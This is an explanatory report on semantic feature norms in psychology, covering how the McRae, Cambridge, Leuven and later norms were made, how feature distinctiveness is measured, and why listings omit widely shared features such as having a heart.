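# Why people list distinctive features of concepts, and what feature norms leave out

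## What are feature norms, and what do they leave out?

Feature norms are tables of what people write when psychologists ask them to describe ordinary things. A participant sees the word "cow" and lists what is true of cows. Most people write that a cow moos. They seldom write that it has a heart, although they would agree at once if asked. Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues observe in *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings* that people describing a dog tend to mention its tail rather than its liver or the cells and molecules it consists of.

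How much the tables leave out, and what kind of thing, matters because psychologists use them as a model of what people know, and computer scientists have used them as the answer key when they test language models. The omissions follow a pattern. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, repeat a warning from the makers of the most widely used English norms that the lists favour information that tells one concept from another, and that few of the features in them hold for large numbers of concepts. Having a heart is the kind of feature that gets left out, because so many animals share it.

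### From a word to a table

In this literature, a concept is what a person knows about a kind of thing that a word names, such as cow or chair. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have long argued over the term, and Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, asked 52 specialists to vote on definitions of this and related terms. Ninety-eight percent endorsed an account of concepts as "coherent, relatively stable (but not static) units of knowledge in long-term memory". One member of the group, Marina Bedny, wrote in a dissent that the definition gave too much weight to features and too little to the theories in which people embed them. Even young children know that dogs, unlike chairs and rocks, eat, breathe, grow and come from other dogs.

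A feature is a short statement that is true of some concept, such as "has wings". Many authors write "property" for the same thing.

In feature listing, a person gets a word and writes down features of it. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, gave each of 300 students a form with 20 words and room for ten features per word. The instructions prompted for how a thing looks, sounds and feels, what people use it for, and encyclopedic facts about it. Thirty students described each word. The researchers then merged different wordings of the same feature, such as "used for transport" and "people use it for transportation". A feature's production frequency is the number of those 30 students who listed it.

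Production frequency does not measure how true a feature is of a concept. Twenty-two students wrote "has feathers" for ostrich and only 16 wrote it for eagle, though both birds have feathers. Only 13 of the 30 students wrote that an eagle flies, but the other 17 surely knew that too.

McRae and colleagues turned the counts into a table with a row for each concept, a column for each feature, and the production frequency in each cell. They kept a feature for a concept only if at least five of the 30 students had listed it. The later and larger McRae norms, which cover 541 concepts, use the same cut-off. The 1997 table has 190 concepts and 1,242 features, which makes about 236,000 cells. Fewer than 3,000 of them are nonzero, so almost 99% of the table is zeros.

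In feature verification, participants see a concept and a feature together, such as "alligator" and "has legs", and decide whether the feature is true of the concept. Because they don't have to come up with the features themselves, verification brings out knowledge that listing misses. It is also far more work, since somebody has to judge every possible pair.

Psychologists wanted such tables because many theories of meaning treat a concept as a bundle of features and explain the similarity between a cat and a dog by the features they share. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* that testing such a theory requires an estimate of the features people's concepts are likely to contain, and that norms provide one the researcher did not make up.

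### Measuring distinctiveness

Some features narrow down which concept is being described a great deal, and others hardly at all. The usual measure of this is distinctiveness, which Mirman and Magnuson define as 1/C, where C is the number of concepts in the set that have the feature.

The table shows what is true of each concept in a toy set of four (cow, dog, robin and chair), whether or not people would list it. The chair is an ordinary one with four legs.

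| Feature | Cow | Dog | Robin | Chair | C | Distinctiveness (1/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moos | yes | no | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| has wings | no | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| has a heart | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | 1/3 |
| has four legs | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 | 1/3 |
| can be touched | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 1/4 |

"Moos" gets the highest possible score and "has a heart" gets 1/3. Devereux and colleagues also sort features into two groups, using labels that are common in the field. A distinctive feature occurs in one or two concepts of the set, and a shared feature occurs in three or more. By that rule, "has a heart" is a shared feature even in this small set.

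The number 1/C has another reading. Suppose that all anyone knows about a thing is that it has a heart. How likely is it to be a cow? Psychologists call this probability, the chance of the concept given the feature, cue validity. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(cow | heart) = P(heart | cow) × P(cow) ÷ [sum over all concepts of P(heart | concept) × P(concept)].

Suppose each of the four concepts has probability 1/4 and a feature is either present or absent, so that P(heart | concept) is 1 or 0. The numerator is then 1/4. The denominator is 1/4 for each of the three concepts with a heart, or 3/4. The result is 1/3, or 1/C.

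The match depends on both assumptions. Suppose that 50% of the things that turn up in a household are dogs, 30% are chairs, 10% are cows, and 10% are robins. The probability that something with a heart is a cow is then 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and the probability that it is a dog is 5/7, but the distinctiveness of "has a heart" is still 1/3. "Moos" keeps its cue validity of 1 for cow however common cows are, because nothing else in the set moos.

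A feature's distinctiveness also depends on which concepts are in the set. If we remove the dog and the robin, "has a heart" scores 1, since it now separates the cow from the chair perfectly. Devereux and colleagues noticed this problem in the McRae norms, where dandelion was the only flower, so even "is a flower" came out as unique to dandelions. When they built their own set, they added buttercup, daisy, sunflower and pansy.

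A less obvious problem is that researchers usually calculate C from the lists, which have gaps. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffe and swan, and for few other things. But when asked directly, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. If the feature were listed only for giraffe and swan, it would score 1/2 and count as distinctive, but adding the other three lowers its score to 1/5, which makes it a shared feature. So a feature can look distinctive in the norms only because people didn't mention it for other concepts.

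In one earlier set of norms, which 20 volunteers produced for 64 objects, "distinctiveness" has the opposite of its ordinary meaning. It is the proportion of a category's members for which a feature is characteristic, so a high value marks a feature that the whole category shares. Among the three animals in the toy set, "has a heart" would score 3/3 and "moos" 1/3.

### True, salient, distinctive

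Discussions of feature norms often confuse three properties. A feature can be true of a thing, salient (it comes readily to mind when a person thinks of the thing), or distinctive in the sense of 1/C. "Moos" is all three for a cow, so it is a bad example for telling them apart.

"Has fur" is true of bears and salient, since fur is among the first things people picture when they think of a bear. It is not distinctive, because dogs, cats, rabbits and many other animals have fur. If people listed only distinctive features, they would not list fur for bears. A feature can also be distinctive without being salient. Domestic cattle descend from a wild ox called the aurochs, which is true of no other animal in an ordinary set of norms, but hardly anyone would think to list it.

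A feature can be salient even if it is false. Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand, but many people believe they do and associate the behavior with no other bird, so a participant might well list it.

People often disagree about whether a concept has a feature, which the toy table doesn't show. Suresh and colleagues had people verify more than 10,000 pairs of concepts and features, with at least five judgments on each. The judges disagreed on about 40 percent of the pairs, such as whether an alligator has ears. A yes-or-no table still needs one answer for each pair, and that answer depends partly on the experimenters' instructions. In this study, a feature that was sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, counted as true.

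What is salient about a concept changes more than what is true of it. In *The Properties of Personal Semantics*, Tanguay, Thériault and colleagues (2026) point out that one person's list for the same word can change from one occasion to the next, and that only a subset of what someone knows becomes salient at a given time. In their experiment, the question made a large difference to what people listed. Half of 240 adults described things such as families and bedrooms in general, and the other half described their own family or bedroom. The second group listed more features, and the two sets overlapped by only about 46 percent in how often features appeared. People describing their own family still know general facts about families, but personal details can come to mind instead.

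### What an empty cell means

A zero in a table of feature norms means "not listed", not "false" or "unknown". The great majority of the cells are zeros of this kind, and the rest of this report is about what anyone can still learn from such a table.

Some zeros correspond to features the concept doesn't have. None of the 30 students who described an ostrich wrote that it flies, and it doesn't. None wrote that a carrot flies either, though the idea presumably never occurred to them. But the cell for "cow" and "has a heart" would normally also hold a zero, even though cows have hearts, and the table doesn't distinguish these cases.

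Other zeros come from the cut-off. Devereux and colleagues print part of the list that 30 people produced for "turtle", before the final hand-cleaning. Twenty-three people mentioned the shell, 18 that it swims, five that it has four legs, four that it has a tail, three that it eats and two that it has a head. A cut-off of five would keep the legs but drop the tail, which one fewer person mentioned, and the head. For their own norms, they kept every feature that at least two people had listed, and left users to choose a stricter threshold if they wanted one.

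Feature norms also leave out knowledge that people cannot easily put into a phrase. As Kremer and Baroni observe, it is simple to write that people use doors, but awkward to write down where on the door the handle sits and how big it is. Many people can recognise an animal by the way it moves but would struggle to describe the movement. Verification would not easily recover this knowledge either, since somebody has to put a feature into words before anyone can judge it.

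Suresh and colleagues give a rough idea of how many zeros stand for features that are actually true of the concept. Their table from human lists has about 20 features per concept. When they had language models judge every empty cell, with human judgments as a check on the method, the average rose to about 700. That figure overstates the number of separate facts, because the researchers allow that some additions are false positives, and they kept near-synonyms such as "is hairy" and "is furry" apart. The table has around 8,200 features, so on these numbers only about one empty cell in 12 should have been marked true. Most zeros are therefore correct, but there are so many empty cells that the unlisted true features still outnumber the listed ones by more than 30 to one.

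The people who make feature norms know that the lists are incomplete. McRae and colleagues wrote in 1997 that such data are valid because people draw on their knowledge systematically when they list features, but they did not take the lists for a literal record of that knowledge. Researchers who train software on the norms have also noticed these gaps. *Feature2Vec* (2019), which describes a program that predicts the features of a word, reports that many of the program's predictions were reasonable but missing from the norms, and so were not necessarily errors. For example, a program that predicted "has a heart" for cow could be marked wrong if the norms omit that feature.

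## How were the McRae norms and their successors made?

Ken McRae and colleagues established the basic procedure in 1997, and most later feature norms use a modified version of it. People recognise a word such as "couch" faster if they have just read "sofa", and the researchers wanted to know whether shared features explain the speed-up. Others had picked their word pairs by intuition, and some of those pairs, such as knife and hammer, were not very alike. McRae's group measured similarity using lists of features from ordinary people.

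### The 1997 forms

The researchers chose 19 things from each of ten categories: birds, mammals, fruit, vegetables, clothing, furniture, kitchen items, tools, vehicles and weapons. They added the ten category names and divided the 200 words among ten forms of 20. Each form had two words from every category, so a student who described an eagle described at most one other bird.

The researchers handed out most of the forms in psychology classes at McGill University in Montreal. They got back 167 of the first 500 and 80 of the next 200, and collected the last 53 in the laboratory. Students took about 40 minutes, or two minutes a word, and received a lottery ticket or, in some cases, $2.

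The researchers asked students to list as many features as they could, but the form had only ten lines per word. The average list had 9.6 features. Editing may have raised that figure, since the researchers sometimes split one line into two features, but many students must have filled the form or come close. With more lines, some of them might have added "has a heart".

Students said it was "hard" or "strange" to list features for category names such as "furniture" and "mammal", and often wrote examples instead. Examples made up 23 percent of the responses to "furniture" and 17 percent of the responses to "mammal". The researchers reasonably left the category names out of the norms, but as a result the table has no row for "mammal", the natural place to record that mammals have hearts. That fact could be recorded only if students repeated it for horse, tiger and each of the other mammals.

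### From 54,685 responses to 1,242 features

Excluding category names, the researchers had 54,685 responses in the students' own words. They merged synonyms and checked all but the most obvious decisions with three colleagues who did not know what the study was about.

They deleted words such as "usually", "generally" and "can be". They reasoned that production frequency would make up for the loss, because more people should mention a feature if most examples of the thing have it. This holds only loosely, since more students mentioned feathers for ostriches than for eagles.

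They also split compound answers, recording "has 4 wheels" as both "has 4 wheels" and "has wheels" because they assumed the student had given two pieces of information. "Is green or red" became "is green" and "is red". Splitting lets a car and a bicycle share the feature "has wheels" even if every student gave the exact number of wheels. It also adds general features to the table that nobody wrote down in that form.

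In the last step, the researchers kept only features that the students had mentioned at least five times for at least one concept. This removed about seven out of eight features, many of them presumably odd remarks by one or two people, and left 1,242 of the original 9,618. These formed 2,963 concept-feature pairs, or between 15 and 16 per concept. More than half of the pairs describe the thing itself, for example that it has a handle. Another 669 describe what people do with it, and 309 mostly describe what kind of thing it is.

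### The larger norms of 2005

McRae and new co-workers published the larger set in 2005. About 725 people described 541 living and nonliving things, producing 2,526 different features. Antal and de Almeida (2026) review the main English norms in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* and report that the 2005 group collected its data in three phases at different institutions, using booklets of 20 to 24 nouns. Participants again had ten blank lines per noun.

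Researchers have no set way to run a feature-listing task, as *Salient semantics*, a 2024 paper on the method, points out. Many have borrowed from the 2005 instructions, which begin "We want to know how people read words for meaning" and ask for much the same kinds of feature as the 1997 forms.

Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, reused the text with small changes and printed the model answer that goes with it, which describes a duck in 16 entries. The duck is a bird and an animal, it waddles and quacks, it has webbed feet, and people hunt it. None of the entries is a body part or activity that ducks share with nearly all other animals, such as a heart or eating. Participants therefore saw a model answer that left out the same kind of feature their own lists left out. We can't tell from the norms alone how much the example contributed,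 because no group worked without it.

### The Cambridge norms and the turtle

Devereux and colleagues at Cambridge made the CSLB norms partly to replicate the McRae norms. They reused 490 of the 541 McRae concepts, left out those unfamiliar to Britons, such as chickadee and tomahawk, and added others. The first version covers 638 concepts.

The CSLB norms came from only 123 people, all native speakers of British English aged 18 to 40, who worked online at home. Each session covered 30 concepts, took about an hour and paid £6, and some people did as many as 11. Since 30 people described each concept, as in the 1997 study, the average participant must have written more than 150 descriptions, compared with 20 in that study. Each participant's habits therefore had more influence on the CSLB norms.

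For each feature, participants picked a linking word from a drop-down menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or three dots for anything else) and typed the rest. They had to give at least five features per concept. Antal and de Almeida complain that menus of this kind produce unnatural phrases, and cite "does make choice", which the CSLB norms list as a feature of the concept "menu".

Software did much of the editing. It removed words such as "really" and "very", reduced words to their stems, and split "has a long neck" into "has a long neck" and "has a neck". The researchers then corrected the output by hand, for example by removing "does lay", which the software had produced from "does lay eggs".

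To decide whether two phrases meant the same thing, the researchers checked whether the same people had written both. Different people wrote "made of cloth", "made of fabric" and "made of material", so the researchers concluded that the participants were wording the same idea differently. If the same people had written two of the phrases, they might well have meant two different things.

The half-edited list for turtle shows how much these steps matter. It has 23 mentions of the shell but only three of eating and two of a head, so a cut-off of five deletes eating and the head. The cut-off also deletes two other features of nearly every animal, "has skin" (four mentions) and "does move" (three).

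Even these low counts overstate how many people wrote the general features. The two people counted for "has head" are the same two who wrote "has small head", so the splitting rule produced the general feature and neither of them needed to write it. Three of the four people counted for "has skin" had written that the skin was scaly or tough. They had presumably noticed something particular about a turtle's skin, and the software then added the fact that a turtle has skin.

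The cut-off applies to all features, not only general ones, so it also removes the turtle's flippers, with four listings, and its beak, with three. Merging different wordings can keep a feature that would otherwise fall just short. Four people wrote that the turtle "is endangered" and two others expressed the same idea with a different linking word, so the feature has six listings once someone combines them.

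General features do worse because few people mention them for any concept. Suppose that each person who describes an animal has a one in ten chance of writing that it eats, which is the rate for the turtle, and that people answer independently. Among 30 people, the expected number of mentions is three. The probability of reaching five is

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] = 1 − 0.82 = 0.18,

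where P(k) is the binomial probability that exactly k of the 30 mention it. So "eats" would survive for roughly one animal in six. In a set with a dozen animals, that is about two of them, and a feature recorded for two concepts counts as distinctive. A cut-off can therefore do more than delete a general feature. It can leave the feature attached to a couple of animals by chance, where it looks like something special about them.

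### Dandelions and other lonely concepts

Devereux and colleagues compared their norms with the McRae norms on the 415 concepts that appear in both. They applied the cut-off of five to both sets and left out category statements, such as "is a bird", which researchers in this field do not normally treat as true features. The table gives averages per concept.

| | McRae norms | CSLB norms |
|---|---|---|
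| All features | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Shared features | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Distinctive features | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Mean distinctiveness (1/C) | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Some of the gap between the British and North American norms probably comes from the editing, since software that merges and splits phrases consistently should leave fewer features that look unique only because of their wording. The choice of concepts may also explain some of it, but the British participants did not know more about familiar things like cows and chairs than the North American ones.

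Devereux and colleagues tried to include at least one related concept for every concept in their set, to avoid falsely unique features like those of the McRae dandelion. One related concept is not always enough. If the only flowers in a set are a dandelion and a daisy, the distinctiveness of "is a flower" drops from 1 to 1/2, but the feature still counts as distinctive because it belongs to only two concepts. Devereux and colleagues added four flowers, which lowers the score to 1/5 and makes the feature shared.

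No set of norms includes every concept, so a count of distinctive features is hard to interpret without the list of concepts behind it. Antal and de Almeida compared the McRae and CSLB norms on a smaller group of 157 concepts, again with a cut-off of five. They found an average of 6.9 distinctive features per concept in the McRae norms, where Devereux and colleagues had found 4.1, and 6.3 in the CSLB norms, where Devereux and colleagues had found 3.4. The smaller set may not explain the whole difference, because the 157 concepts are not a random selection from the 415 and the two groups of researchers may have treated category statements differently.

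The McRae and CSLB norms differ in their participants, country, form, software and concepts, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise from 8.2 to 11 shared features is due to any one of these differences.

The McRae norms have 446 features that are shared across concepts and the CSLB norms have 598, and 341 of these features appear in both sets.

### Most features are rare, but most of a concept's features are shared

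About four in five of the features in the 1997 norms (1,002 of 1,242) occur in only one or two concepts. Taken alone, this figure exaggerates how much people describe things by what sets them apart, because about two-thirds of an average concept's features are shared in the later norms (8.2 out of 12.2), and about three-quarters are shared in the CSLB norms.

Most of the different features in a set of norms can be distinctive even if most of the features listed for each concept are shared. This is because a shared feature is listed under several concepts but counts as only one different feature. Suppose participants gave each of ten animals fur, four legs and a sound of its own. That makes 12 different features, and ten of them, the sounds, are distinctive. But each animal has two shared features and only one distinctive one.

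In the McRae norms, distinctive features make up roughly two-thirds or more of the different features but only one-third of the entries. The 415 concepts have an average of 8.2 shared features each, which makes about 3,400 entries. These entries come from 446 different shared features, so each feature appears in seven or eight concepts on average. Distinctive features account for about 1,700 entries, and since none of them occurs in more than two concepts, there must be at least 850 different ones.

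People leave out only some shared features. They often write that swans have wings and feathers, lay eggs and fly, as most other birds do, but they seldom write that a swan eats, moves or has skin.

The features missing from the norms are mainly those that apply across a whole domain, such as animals. A shared feature belongs to seven or eight concepts on average, whereas "has a heart" would be true of practically all 49 land animals in the comparison of the two norms, and of the birds as well. The number varies widely, and a feature such as "made of metal" presumably recurs far more than eight times. Still, the typical shared feature belongs to a small group, such as a family of tools or a few kinds of fruit.

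People do record that a concept belongs to a whole domain in one way, by naming the domain. Ten participants wrote that the turtle is an animal and ten that it is a reptile, so both statements would pass a cut-off of five. A reader who knows about animals can infer from "is an animal" that the turtle eats and has a heart, but a program that treats each feature as a separate column can't. Devereux and colleagues left these statements out when they compared shared and distinctive features.

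### More words, more people and pictures

Later researchers have mostly tried to cover more concepts or to get more answers for each one. Buchanan and colleagues covered the most words. They recruited 198 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to describe 1,914 new words, with 30 people per word. They then combined the results with their own earlier norms, the McRae norms, and another published set, for a total of 4,436 concepts. About 70 percent are nouns, and the rest are mainly adjectives and verbs.

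Unlike McRae, who kept short phrases, they broke every answer into single words and reduced the words to their roots. "Leave", "leaving" and "left" became one feature, while "four legs" became two, "four" and "leg". This made it easy to process thousands of concepts, and it matches the way many computer models of meaning count words. But it changes what counts as a shared feature, since a dog with four legs and a car with four wheels would now have "four" in common.

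Their cut-off was also different. They kept a feature if at least 16 percent of participants listed it (five people out of 30) or if it was among the top five for that word. Some of their older concepts had 60 to 70 descriptions each, so a feature needed ten or more mentions to meet the percentage rule. The average concept ended up with between six and seven features, about half as many as in the McRae norms.

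Other researchers showed people pictures instead of words. Hovhannisyan, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, asked 566 people on Mechanical Turk to list features for photographs of 995 objects. They wanted to know what makes some pictures easier to remember than others, and the existing norms covered only words. Each person listed five features for each of 40 pictures in a session, and the researchers kept features mentioned at least three times.

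A photograph shows participants which duck or basket to think of, but it also shows details unrelated to ducks or baskets in general. Antal and de Almeida point to a photograph of a toy basket overflowing with toys. Many of the features people listed for it, such as "has toys" and "is full of toys", describe the contents of the picture rather than the basket.

Antal and de Almeida went back to simple black-and-white drawings, using 260 that Joan Snodgrass and Mary Vanderwart published in 1980 and that psychologists still use widely. One hundred people each went through all 260 in about two hours. For every drawing, they named the object and its category, then wrote the first three features that came to mind, each in one word. Because the category had its own box, they didn't have to use one of their three features to say that a turtle is an animal.

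The researchers describe 100 people per object as a larger sample than any earlier norms had, and it does improve estimates of how many people would mention a given feature. But it does not produce longer lists, since 100 people giving three answers each produce 300 responses per object, and the 30 students per word in 1997 gave an average of 288. The 1997 students wrote until they ran out of lines or ideas, while the new participants were told to give the first three words that came to mind. A feature that people think of fifth or sixth is therefore unlikely to be listed, however many people take part.

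For the 157 concepts in common, with a cut-off of five mentions, the drawings produced 13.8 features per object, of which 10.8 were shared and 3.0 distinctive. Antal and de Almeida suggest that people who see a picture tend to name visible properties that many objects have, and that the limit of three answers may also have contributed. The one-word rule probably favours shared features too. They reduced "long-necked" to "neck", for example, which turns one of the most recognisable facts about a giraffe into something it shares with most other mammals. Five mentions is a much looser standard among 100 people than among 30, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those for the McRae norms.

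The table sets the procedures side by side. For Buchanan and colleagues it describes only the new words.

| Norms | Concepts | People per concept | Prompt | Room for answers | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae and colleagues, 1997 | 190 | 30 | word | ten lines | 5 people |
| McRae norms, 2005 | 541 | 30 | word | ten lines | 5 people |
| Devereux and colleagues | 638 | 30 | word | at least five features | 2 people |
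| Buchanan and colleagues | 1,914 | 30 | word | open text box | 16% of people, or top five |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | 995 | about 30 | photograph | five features | 3 people |
| Antal and de Almeida | 260 | 100 | line drawing | three single words | left to the user |

Antal and de Almeida also published every raw response, so other researchers can redo the editing and choose their own threshold. This can restore features that a threshold removed, but many general features are missing from the raw responses too, because no participant wrote them down.

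Buchanan and colleagues likewise caution against treating their lists as an exact picture of a concept in memory, because participants report what stands out and may be describing one particular example, such as their own dog. They suggest asking people directly whether each feature applies to each member of a category, as researchers at Leuven in Belgium had done for a set of Dutch norms.

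## How do we know that people know more than they list?

The simplest way to find out whether people know a feature they did not list is to ask them about it. Psychologists did this two decades before McRae's students filled in their forms, although they wanted to repair the lists, not measure how much was missing.

### Two judges and 120 ordinary things

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, wanted to know why people consider a chair a better example of furniture than a radio. They suspected that the best examples of a category share the most features with its other members. To test this, they had to count how many members have each feature.

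Rosch and Mervis (1975) chose 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of 400 students listed the features of six items, one per category, with a minute and a half for each, so 20 students covered each item. A feature's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its features' scores.

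Gaps in the lists distort these scores. If ten pieces of furniture have legs but the students mention legs for only nine, the tenth piece loses all ten points it should get from that feature, and each of the other nine loses one.

Two judges therefore went through the tables and deleted features that were clearly false of an item. Where students had listed a feature for one item, the judges also added it to any other item in the category that clearly had it. They could not add features of their own, and they changed nothing if they disagreed or either was unsure. Rosch and Mervis report that changes were infrequent.

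Rosch and Mervis's tables had fewer gaps to begin with, because they credited an item with a feature if even one of the 20 students had written it. If one person in ten mentions that an animal eats, as with the turtle in the Cambridge norms, the probability that at least one of 20 people mentions it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, compared with 0.18 for reaching the McRae cut-off. So this result doesn't necessarily mean that people leave out very little.

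The judges also considered only features that somebody had listed for the category. If no student wrote that any vehicle has weight, the table could not contain that fact. This affects one of the study's main results, that four of the six categories had only one feature true of all 20 members, such as "you eat it" for fruit, and the other two had none.

Students and audiences who heard this result tended to object that the members must have many features in common, even when they couldn't name one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis thought this was an illusion that arises because people picture the best examples. A car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train had 36 features in common, while a horse, blimp, pair of skates, wheelbarrow and elevator had only two. The objectors were right in the sense that all ten have weight and take up space, but features this general don't distinguish vehicles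 from other objects. Rosch and Mervis's claim was about salient features, and it holds for those.

### Sedans, carburetors and pine trees

The next year, in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) used a larger panel and a stricter rule to compare names at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". Two hundred students listed features for 90 names, with 20 students per name, and the researchers kept the features that at least six of the 20 had listed.

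Seven other students then took forms home. Each form listed a general name, an ordinary name and two specific names across the top, and down the side, every feature that had passed the cut-off for any of the four. The students marked which features were true of each name. The researchers added or removed a feature only if all seven agreed.

The panel removed about as many features as it added. Across the nine families of names, the average for middle-level names such as "chair" went from 9.8 features to 9.9. "Furniture" lost all three of its features because none was true of every piece of furniture. The average for specific kinds of vehicle, such as "sports car" and "city bus", rose from 11.2 features to 16.8. "Bird" rose from 11 to 14, and the averages for trees and fish rose at every level.

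The unanimity rule and the small pool of features both limited what the panel could add. The amended list for "apple" includes that it has a stem, core, skin and seeds, is juicy, round and sweet, grows on trees and is something you eat, but not that it contains water or consists of cells. The panel could have added a heart to the list for "eagle" only if six of 20 students had already listed one for "eagle", "bird" or one of the two kinds of eagle on the same form.

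Rosch and colleagues also checked whether people would list different features with the objects in front of them. Two paid participants each found 20 examples of nine kinds of thing, including guitars, apples, hammers and fish, and described each example for a minute and a half. Both wrote down every feature on the panel's amended lists, and on average they added only one more per kind of thing. There were only two participants, and they were told to leave out what the objects are for, but their lists suggest that looking at a fish does not remind people of most of the features they leave out when they read the word "fish".

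Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, reanalysed these lists with more attention to the judges' changes. Students had listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp", although a desk lamp has the same parts as any other lamp, and the judges added the missing parts. From such changes, Tversky and Hemenway inferred that people know that sedans have carburetors and that pine trees have trunks, even if the words "sedan" and "pine tree" do not prompt them to write it. They concluded that the amended lists reflect what people know, whereas the original lists reflect how people perform in a listing task.

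The evidence for this inference is indirect, because the judges and the listers were different people. The judges' answers show that students in general can confirm that sedans have carburetors, but not that the students who left carburetors out knew that sedans have them. This hardly matters for the trunk of a pine tree, but it might for carburetors, which some of the listers may never have heard of.

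In their own feature lists for plants and animals, Tversky and Hemenway had ten students judge every feature that at least two people had listed for a name or its relatives. They added a feature if a majority of the students accepted it. Under this looser rule, parts rose from 25 percent to 40 percent of the features of "plant" and "animal". The majority also accepted a tail as a feature of animals in general, although adult frogs and humans don't have one, so a majority rule can add features that are true only of most members of a category.

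### Hearts and gears

None of these panels judged whether a robin has a heart, because they were only given features that people had already mentioned. In a note to a paper on the parts of objects, Murphy (1991) pointed out that people generally don't list internal parts such as hearts, kidneys, wires and gears. He saw this as a small part of a larger problem, which is that any two objects share a very large and probably infinite number of features, and people pay attention to only a few of them.

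If Murphy is right, there is no total number of features that a person knows about cows, and so no percentage of them that a list captures. A cow is smaller than a cathedral, heavier than a spoon and unable to read, and anyone could keep adding such facts. Researchers can measure how much a list leaves out only against a fixed set of features. The estimate of 700 true features per concept, for example, depends on the 8,200 features in that table, and would have been higher if the table had included more.

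### The Leuven norms

The Dutch norms from Leuven use a much larger set of features and apply it to many more things. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers, 2023) summarises how the Leuven researchers made them. First, 1,003 people each listed ten features for between six and ten words, which included 129 animals and 166 artifacts (man-made things). Four judges then decided which features were true of which things. They considered hundreds of features for every animal and more than a thousand for every artifact, so one complete set of judgments for the artifacts alone required at least 166,000 decisions. Psychologists call the resulting table an applicability matrix.

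The main difference from the earlier panels is that the judges compared features across all the animals, not just within a family of related names. If somebody wrote "can breathe" for one animal, the judges considered whether each of the other 128 could breathe too. This gives general features a much better chance of entering the table, because one mention is enough to put a feature before the judges. If 20 people describe each animal and only one description in 1,000 mentions breathing, the probability that at least one of the 2,580 descriptions mentions it is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁸⁰, or about 0.92. A feature that almost nobody lists for any particular animal will therefore probably end up in the table for all of them.

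The table still depends on how many of the four judges have to agree. Suresh and colleagues counted a feature as true only if all four said yes, a rule that marks "can become dirty" as false for dogs. Where a language model said yes for an animal and this rule marked the feature as false, the most common features included "has a skin" and "has a mouth." Requiring all four votes can exclude features that are true but slightly odd to be asked about. If each judge independently has a 90 percent chance of saying yes to such a feature, all four will say yes only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so about a third of the true pairs are marked false. If three votes are enough, 95 percent are marked true.

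The opposite mistake becomes more likely if one yes is enough to accept a feature. If each of the four judges has a 10 percent chance of accepting a false feature, at least one of them will accept it 34 percent of the time.

| Study | Judges | Features they judged | Needed to credit a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch and Mervis | 2 | any listed for the same category | both find it clearly true |
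| Rosch and colleagues | 7 | listed by six of 20 for a name or its relatives | all 7 |
| Tversky and Hemenway, plants and animals | 10 | listed by two people for a name or its relatives | a majority |
| Leuven norms | 4 | listed for any animal, or for any artifact | all 4, as Suresh and colleagues counted |

The pool also contains some odd features. Judges had to decide whether animals are smaller than a lorry, occasionally appear in films, and "don't have 1000 paws". The last one probably comes from somebody describing a centipede, since the Dutch word for centipede means "thousand-foot". It is true of every animal in the set, but nobody would think to list it for a horse.

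The Leuven judges did not consider animal features for artifacts or the reverse, so nobody had to decide whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur. This saved a great deal of work on questions with obvious answers. But as a result, the table shows hardly any similarity between a tiger and a pillow, although both come in different sizes and can get dirty.

Verification can fill in many more cells, though how many depends on the set of things and features. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) repeated the two Leuven steps for 30 things, using the language model GPT-3 in place of people. Verification raised the number of filled cells from 786 to 7,845 out of 17,400.

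Few researchers do this with people because of the cost. Each new concept adds a row to the table, and the new features people list for it add columns, so the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts, not exponentially as Suresh and colleagues write in the 2023 paper. Doubling the concepts therefore means about four times as many questions. In their later study of 786 concepts, Suresh and colleagues paid 556 people $1.40 per session to verify about 10,000 pairs, or at least $778 in total. Their full table has about 6.4 million pairs, and having people verify all of them at the same price would cost about half a million dollars.

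### "Can fly"

People also omit features less obscure than breathing. In the Leuven lists, "can fly" appears 203 times across 30 kinds of bird. At least 20 people described each bird, so they mentioned flying in at most 34 percent of descriptions. Some of the birds may be flightless, but even if five were, the figure for the rest would be at most 41 percent. Similarly, 13 of the 30 McRae students who described the eagle mentioned flying.

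For the word "birds" itself, people listed "can fly" 20 times. The percentage depends on how many people described the word. The 1,003 participants wrote at most 10,030 descriptions, which would average 34 per word even if they had described only the 295 animals and artifacts. If "birds" got 34 descriptions, 59 percent of them included "can fly". The figure would fall to 34 percent only if nearly 60 people had described the word, far more than the average.

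So people probably mention flying much more often for birds in general than for particular birds, although most particular birds fly. Tversky and Hemenway found the same pattern for trunks, which people list for "tree" but leave out for "pine tree". As with the eagle, nobody doubts that the people who left out flying knew about it, so we can see the omission without a panel of judges.

### Remembering or working it out

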